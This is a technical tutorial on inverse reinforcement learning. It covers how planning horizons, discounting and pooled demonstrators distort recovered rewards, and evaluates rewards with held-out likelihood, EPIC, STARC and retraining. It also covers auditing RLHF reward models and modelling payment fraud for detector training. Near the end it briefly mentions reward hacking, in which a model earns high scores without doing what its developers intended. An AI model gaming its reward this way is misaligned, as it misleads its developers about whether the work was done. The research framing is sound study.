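A person who looks only a short way ahead can seem not to mind bad consequences. Suppose a driver can take a plain road, worth 0, or a scenic road, worth +1, that always leads into a traffic jam worth −3. A driver who followed the soft policy would take the scenic road on 12 per cent of trips, while one who considered only the next place would take it on 73 per cent. A learner that assumes full planning and knows the value of the scenery would infer that the jam is worth 0 to this second driver.

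The error shows up in choices made closer to the jam. At another junction, where the driver chooses between the same jam and a plain road, the driver enters the jam on only 5 per cent of trips. With equal numbers of trips from both junctions, the best single weight for the jam is about −0.98. With that weight, the model predicts that the driver takes the scenic road on 50 per cent of trips from the first junction and enters the jam on 27 per cent of trips from the second. The recorded figures are 73 and 5 per cent. If a model's errors depend on how far ahead the consequences lie, the expert probably plans over a shorter horizon than the model.

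Skalse and Abate show that assuming a wrong discount factor is just as bad in the worst case as assuming wrong transition probabilities, although it is a milder form of the same mistake. Suppose a learner assumes γ = 0.9, and its reward for the road map includes an extra 90 for entering X and −100 for leaving it. These cancel for the learner, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, but for a driver with γ = 0.91 they add up to −1. The worst-case result holds for any difference between the two discount factors, however small. In practice, researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. A task with a natural end and no discounting avoids this choice, as long as the expert doesn't discount either.

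### Several experts, or one who changes

So far each expert has had one reward. Suppose that two drivers make the same number of trips on the map with the direct road. The first passes X on 90 per cent of trips and Y on 10 per cent, and the second does the reverse. Each follows the path model, with weights of 2.20 for the favourite place and −2.20 for the other. Their combined trips average 0.5 visits to each place, so the learner gives both places a weight of zero.

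| Route | Recorded share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| S-X-G | 41% | 25% |
| S-Y-G | 41% | 25% |
| S-Y-X-G | 9% | 25% |
| S-G | 9% | 25% |

The route shares reveal a problem even though the feature counts match perfectly. The usual guarantee of equal return no longer helps either driver, because each earns 1.76 per trip under their own reward, while a policy that matches the average counts earns 0 under both. One driver who prefers X on weekdays and Y at weekends would produce the same data. If the data include who made each trip and when, the learner can fit separate rewards. Otherwise, it has to group the trips and fit the rewards at the same time.

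The learner may also change the behavior it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They say an action overrides a person's reward when it leads the person to behave in a way that scores badly under that reward. To apply this definition, the learner must still know which reward is the person's own.

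Pooling data from experts who share a reward but differ in skill can distort the ratio between the learned weights as well as their size. On the same map, suppose X is worth 2.20 and Y is worth 1.10 to everyone. A driver with β = 1 passes X on 90 per cent of trips and Y on 75 per cent, while a driver with β = 0 passes each on 50 per cent. Pooling equal numbers of their trips gives weights of 0.85 for X and 0.51 for Y. Both weights are too small, as expected, but their ratio is 1.66 instead of 2. The earlier advice to rely on ratios therefore works only if everyone in the data is equally skilled.

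A common remedy is to give each demonstrator k a separate inverse temperature β_k and fit one shared reward. Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse a version that fixes each β_k in advance, based on how far that demonstrator may fall short of the best return. They prove that this version can fail badly when most demonstrators are poor.

Their counterexample has two actions, A and B, of which A is better. One demonstrator takes A 90 per cent of the time, and three others always take B. With β = 1 for everyone, the best fit gives A a probability of 0.9/4 = 22.5 per cent, so B appears to be better by 1.24 units. Lowering β for the poor demonstrators only increases the number needed to make B appear better. Even at β = 0.1, 13 of them are enough to put B ahead by at least 0.5 units. With any positive β, the model assumes that a demonstrator leans towards the better action, so each additional demonstrator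 who takes B counts as evidence for B.

The feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues avoids this by keeping every reward that fits the declared shortfalls. They scale rewards so that A and B differ by at most 1. If the good demonstrator has a declared shortfall of at most 0.1, B can be at most 0.11 better than A. The other three demonstrators have a declared shortfall of 1, which excludes no rewards, so adding more like them does no harm. More generally, if some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and actions almost as often as the best policy does, and their declared shortfalls are small, then the best policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. A second guarantee does not need a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires that at least one demonstrator's declared shortfall rule out each seriously wrong reward.

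Kim and colleagues tested both methods on 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that carry the agent elsewhere. Each simulated demonstrator knew only some of the portals and took the best route using those. The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
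|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |

When each of 20 demonstrators knows a different portal, maximum entropy gains almost nothing from using all 20 instead of one. For every portal, one demonstrator uses it and 19 walk past because they don't know about it, which the method can only treat as a lack of interest. Giving the demonstrators different temperatures could hardly have helped here, since they are all about equally skilled. It might have helped in the other case, where one demonstrator knew all 20 portals, but the baseline used β = 1 for everyone.

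They found a similar difference with a small language model trained on arithmetic problems that require five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The test measured how often the learned model scored a correct answer above an answer with at most one wrong tool call. Maximum entropy did so 32 per cent of the time on average, worse than the 50 per cent a constant reward would achieve. The feasible-set method averaged 70 per cent, rising from 64 per cent with one demonstrator to 75 per cent with all five.

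These results are good evidence that pooling partly ignorant demonstrators is risky, but they don't show how well either method works with human biases, because the demonstrators were programs with deliberate gaps in their knowledge. The feasible-set method also had the advantage of a comparison policy, assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators, and it chose whichever remaining reward best separated the two. It also needs a limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, which can't be worked out from behaviour alone. When these limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

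## Testing a recovered reward

A recovered reward can reproduce the demonstrations exactly and still misrepresent the expert's preferences, because of reward shaping, redundant features or a habit that looks like a preference. Tests on the trips used for training cannot reveal this. Stronger tests use new trips, a known true reward or a changed environment.

### Matched counts and held-out trips

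The easiest test is to compare the policy's feature counts with the expert's on the training data. With a linear reward, training continues until the two agree, so agreement shows only that the optimiser has converged. If the visitation frequencies are approximate, it may have converged to the wrong weights. The counts can also match when the route shares are wrong, as they did for the two drivers with opposite tastes.

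A stricter test is to set some trips aside before training and compute their average log-likelihood under the trained model, which checks the probabilities of whole routes. On the three-route map, a model that gives every route the same probability scores −1.10. If the driver's true shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, no model's expected score can be above −0.90. These two scores are only 0.2 apart, so a gain of 0.05 is substantial.

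Two models' scores are comparable only if both allow the same paths. The best weights give the driver's ten trips a score of −0.90 when there are three possible routes, but −1.28 when the map includes the direct road. Leaving out routes that the expert never takes raises the score without improving the model's estimate of the expert's preferences. It is also risky, because a held-out trip on an excluded route has probability zero and a score of minus infinity.

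Many studies instead compare the model's best route with the one the expert took. They report the share of distance the two routes have in common or, as in the Google Maps study, how often they match exactly. This suits a navigation system, but it tests only which route the reward ranks first. On the road map, every reward that ranks S-X-G first matches 60 per cent of the trips, including one with weights of (5, −2), which has the wrong sign for X. No reward can match more, because the driver does not always take the same route.

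For the museum visitors, *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the average distance between each recorded path and ten simulated ones. Even a perfect model would have a positive error if visitors vary, so the error is useful only for comparing models. The measure tests how well a model imitates the visitors rather than whether it recovers their true reward, which nobody knows.

### The Pittsburgh taxi study

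In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues compared their method with other methods using route agreement and log-likelihood. They recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers by GPS for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The readings were sparse, so they used a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once, to fit them to the road network. They then split the traces wherever a cab stopped for long enough, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30 per cent of these as too short (fewer than ten road segments), too circular or too noisy. They trained on 20 per cent of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

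The network had over 300,000 road segments, and the outcome of every turn was deterministic. The 22 features measured the miles driven on each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of straight, left, right, hard left and hard right transitions. All the drivers shared one set of weights. Each model received the start and destination of a test trip and predicted the route between them.

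| Model | Distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Local choice model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Local choice model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Path model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

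Ziebart and colleagues report that the path model's improvements are significant at the 1 per cent level on all three measures. Its lead over the fastest route is 6.4 percentage points of distance, but the local choice model's learned costs already account for 5.4 of those points. Most of the gain therefore comes from learning costs from trips, and about one point comes from the path model. The difference in log-probability is larger in practical terms, because the path model typically gives the driver's actual route about 2.9 times the probability that the local model does.

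Part of that difference may arise because the path model was restricted to reasonably good routes. Ziebart and colleagues do not say whether they restricted the local model the same way. If they did not, the path model had the same kind of advantage that accounts for the gap between −0.90 and −1.28 on the road map.

They also describe the log-probability inconsistently, as an average over training trips in the text and over withheld trips in the table's caption. The inconsistency matters little because, with 22 feature weights, a fixed cost per road segment and about 1,850 training trips, a standard approximation puts the expected benefit from overfitting at 23/1,850 ≈ 0.01 per trip.

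In a further test, the model had to guess which of five destinations a driver was heading for from the first part of the trip. By Bayes' rule, the probability of destination g after a partial trip from A to B is

P(g | trip so far) ∝ P(g) Z(B to g) / Z(A to g),

where each Z sums the exponentiated rewards of all routes between the two places. Suppose a driver on the three-route map is equally likely to be heading for X or G. With the fitted weights, a driver heading for G turns towards Y at S on 40 per cent of trips, and one heading for X does so on 14 per cent. Seeing that turn lowers the probability of X from 50 to 26 per cent. This task needs realistic probabilities for poor routes as well as good ones, so it is more demanding than naming the best route.

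All these results concern imitation. Ziebart and colleagues plotted the learned costs of turns and road types, measured in seconds, but had no true costs to compare them with. The training and test trips came from the same drivers, city and weeks, so the study does not test predictions for new drivers or after a change to the roads. It also does not test the 2008 approximation for random outcomes, because every action in the study had a certain outcome.

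### Return under a known reward

To test the reward itself, researchers usually build an environment in which they choose the true reward and generate the demonstrations from it. The expected value difference is the return lost by planning with the learned reward R̂ instead of the true reward R:

EVD = J_R(best policy under R) − J_R(best policy under R̂),

where J_R is the expected return under the true reward.

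*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this measure on Objectworld, a standard benchmark with coloured objects on a 32 by 32 grid, where the agent moves at random 30 per cent of the time. A cell is worth +1 near objects of two particular colours, −1 near only the first colour, and 0 elsewhere. The other colours are distractions. The paper reports the measure for the best policy and the soft policy under each learned reward, and repeats the test on four new grids with the objects in different places. Its most strongly curved distance-based reward did best in all these tests as the number of demonstrations grew. These results are much better evidence about the reward than the museum results, because the reward also had to work on new layouts.

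An EVD of zero in one environment is weak evidence that the recovered reward is correct. Suppose the driver's true weights are (−1.10, −1.79) and a learner returns (+1, −1). The best route on the original map is S-X-G under both, so the EVD is zero even though the learned weight on X has the wrong sign. If the direct road opens, S-X-G is still the best route under the learned reward, and the EVD rises to 1.10. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call such results false positives in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They also warn of false negatives, where the reward is right but the reinforcement-learning algorithm fails to find a good policy for it.

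Researchers can also compare the learned weights directly with the true ones. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* does this on a 6-by-6 grid with 20 paths, half from an agent that prefers grass and half from one that prefers rocks. Its algorithm also infers which cells are forbidden. It correctly identified the water cells but also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither agent had visited them. An EVD computed for the same two agents might have missed this mistake, since they had no reason to enter those cells.

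### Distances that ignore shaping

Comparing weights directly fails when two rewards look different but are equivalent. Gleave and colleagues address this with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which requires no policy training. It first replaces each reward by

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. This removes potential shaping. If shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and m is the average potential, the four terms change by

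γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), γ²m − γΦ(s′), Φ(s) − γm, and γm − γ²m,

and these changes add up to zero. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

With equal coverage of the five roads on the original map, the EPIC distance from the driver's true weights is 0.65 for weights of (+1, −1) and 0.20 for the weights after ten training updates, (−0.34, −1.12). Both have an EVD of zero on that map, so EPIC reveals an error that doesn't show up in the planner's return. However, EPIC doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. Doubling the true weights leaves the distance at zero but changes the predicted route shares, so forecasting behaviour still requires checking the likelihood of held-out trips.

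Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of a reward, and K is larger when the coverage distribution neglects transitions that the best policies use. The guarantee holds even for new transition probabilities, but it is loose. With γ = 0.9, D = 0.1 and the ideal K = 1, the bound is 16‖R‖, while an agent that collected ‖R‖ at every step would earn only 10‖R‖ in total.

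EPIC draws s and s′ independently, so it evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a jump from G back to Y. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate on these transitions because training never covered them. It proposes an alternative that accounts for the environment's transition probabilities.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also use the transition probabilities, and their family of distances ignores redistribution as well as shaping. One version replaces each reward by the average, over possible next states, of

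R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′),

where V is the value of some fixed policy under R. It then rescales the results to the same size before measuring the distance. They prove that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss of return relative to the range of possible returns. EPIC has no such guarantee.

One reward gives 2 whether the shortcut is clear or blocked, and the misleading alternative gives −198 for clear and +202 for blocked. When the shortcut is clear half the time, the STARC distance between them is zero. The EPIC distance, using coverage that takes each road half the time, is 0.70, which is close to the value for unrelated rewards. If the shortcut is clear 51 per cent of the time, the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so the large EPIC distance was justified. STARC is therefore the better choice when the environment's transition probabilities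 are known, while EPIC is the more cautious choice if they may change.

In 49,152 comparisons on small random MDPs, the correlation with the actual loss of return was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for the 2022 distance and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. At these correlations, a distance can still be wrong about a particular pair of rewards. Distances are also less reliable when they are estimated from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct value was zero. The estimates still ranked several rewards in the expected order, so the team considers them usable for ranking.

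### Retraining in a changed environment

In the most demanding test, researchers discard the policy from training and train a new one using only the recovered reward, first in the original environment and then in a changed one. Gleave and colleagues did this in a simulated maze where the agent goes around a wall to reach a goal, and they changed the maze by moving the wall. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

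| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return of the policy from training | New policy, same maze | New policy, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences between paths | 0.06 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, state-only reward | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
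| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, state-action reward | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", designed to mislead the tests | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same rewards failed, even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest the rewards were reasonable only on the transitions the first policy used, whereas a policy that starts from scratch tries many others. A researcher who tested only the original policies would have judged both rewards a success.

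How informative an EPIC distance is depends on its coverage distribution. The Mirage reward equals the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 when the coverage distribution came from expert paths alone. The table's value of 0.40 comes from a distribution that mixes expert paths with random exploration.

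The result of retraining also depends on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the changed maze, the reward learned from preferences produced a better policy than the true reward did, which can only be due to the training. Researchers should therefore also train a policy on the true reward as a control.

Outside simulations, researchers rarely have a true reward to compare with the recovered one, but they can still test the recovered reward when the environment changes. Suppose the direct road from S to G opens after training. The original weights and the sparse reward that fits the same ten trips predict different shares of trips on that road, and about 14 new trips would be enough to separate the two predictions by two standard errors. Researchers with data from before and after a road closure can therefore run this kind of test.

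### Language models trained on a known reward

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores outputs in place of human judges. An auditor might want to infer that reward from the outputs alone. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this with a known reward. They used a classifier's toxicity scores to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They then used a maximum-margin method, rather than a maximum-entropy one, to look for a reward that scored each trained model's outputs above those of the original model.

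The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the true reward. They are therefore useful toxicity detectors but not exact copies of the true reward, which would have repeated the classifier's mistakes. Training for 60 epochs gave 60 different rewards, and several were about equally accurate but differed widely in the scores they gave toxic and non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because it reflects the variety of human preferences, but it is a weakness for an auditor who wants to know which reward the developer used.

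They also retrained models on the recovered rewards, which tests the reward itself and not only the imitation. The smaller model's probability of toxic output was 12.4 per cent before RLHF, 6.7 per cent after training on the true reward and 6.2 per cent after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. The larger model's result is weak evidence, because even the true reward hardly changed its toxicity.

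Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a distribution over rewards instead of a single one, for models with up to 8 billion parameters. Given one output from the trained model and one from the original model for the same prompt, they assume that the probability of preferring the trained model's output is

exp(αR(o⁺)) / (exp(αR(o⁺)) + exp(αR(o⁻))).

This is the path model with only two paths and an inverse temperature α. Treating a whole output as one action also removes most of the shaping problem, because any constant added for a prompt cancels when two outputs are compared. On a second task, helpfulness, the recovered rewards ranked about 73 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

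They divided the data into five rounds and updated the distribution after each. When they retrained a language model on the average reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off mid-sentence. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, without these failures. Retraining thus exposed a fault in the first reward that affected text quality as well as toxicity.

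Bou and colleagues also take the narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. This is less convincing because their approximation treats the reward weights as independent. If two features were exact duplicates, the data could determine only the sum of their weights, yet the reported uncertainty about each weight would still shrink with every round.

Two related papers also focus on the reward itself. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and reports better results than earlier methods on several measures of detoxification. *IR³* (2026) recovers a separate reward network and searches it for features linked to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Joselowitz, Bou and their colleagues used short texts and a known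 objective, so their experiments do not show that an auditor could recover the unknown, mixed objectives of a large commercial model.

### Reconstructing payment fraud

He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat fraudsters as the experts. Each action is a payment, described by its card, device, amount, waiting time and other details. A simulator derived from the payment company's risk-control system accepts or rejects each payment. The reward is linear in features such as "switched cards but kept the device after a rejection". Training matches average feature values by alternating between updating the reward and improving a policy with an entropy bonus. At each step the policy chooses from 64 candidate payments, so the learned weights depend on which candidates the program proposes.

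The main purpose is to generate artificial fraud sequences for training fraud detectors. On the company's main detector, these sequences raised the share of fraud caught among the riskiest 2 per cent of payments by 1.62 percentage points. Repeating real fraud examples the same number of times raised it by 1.09 points, so about two thirds of the gain did not require inverse reinforcement learning. The generated sequences had a clearer advantage in ranking payments overall, where repetition slightly lowered the detector's score. Adding the generated sequences lowered recall for two of the four detectors, by 1.61 and 0.05 points.

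In a 30-day live test, two detectors trained with the generated sequences caught 3.19 and 2.84 percentage points more fraud in the riskiest 2 per cent of payments than detectors trained without any extra examples. The company identified 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented losses of $9,738. Extra examples of any kind might have helped, so the test does not establish how much of the improvement came from the learned policy.

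These results test the imitation, but He and colleagues also offer some evidence about the reward. In one fraud case, the reward highlighted rapid retries with several cards at a fixed amount. They turned this pattern into a rule, which matched 3.95 per cent of fraudulent sequences and 0.25 per cent of legitimate ones. The rule is a useful lead for an analyst, but it misses most fraud and does not show that the weights describe what fraudsters want. The study has no known true reward for comparison, and it does not test the learned reward after the payment system's defences change, when a fraudster's preferences would matter most.

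### Diagnosing a failed recovery

The table lists common symptoms, with a likely cause and a check for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature counts never match | The inner loop returns only the best route, or chance produced counts that no policy can reach | Confirm that every action has a positive probability, and replace observed outcomes with their known odds |
| The gradient disagrees with finite differences | Approximate or wrongly indexed visitation frequencies | List all the paths on a small map and count visits by hand |
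| The partition function is infinite or negative | Loops with too small a penalty | Raise the cost per step and solve the recursion as linear equations |
| Weights keep growing | The expert never varies, or never visits some states | Add a penalty and see whether the weights settle |
| Counts match, but the shares of whole routes do not | Several experts, a habit or a missing feature | Fit groups of trips separately and compare route shares again |
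| The best route is usually right, but held-out likelihood is poor | Weights at the wrong scale | Multiply all weights by one factor and fit it on separate validation trips |
| Different weights give the same predictions | Redundant features or shaping | Look for directions in which the feature counts have zero variance |
| The policy from training succeeds, but a new one fails | The reward is accurate only near the training paths | Measure EPIC with broad coverage if the true reward is known, and train a control policy on it |
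| Predictions fail after the environment changes | Shaping, wrong transition probabilities or missing candidate paths | Fit data from before and after the change together |
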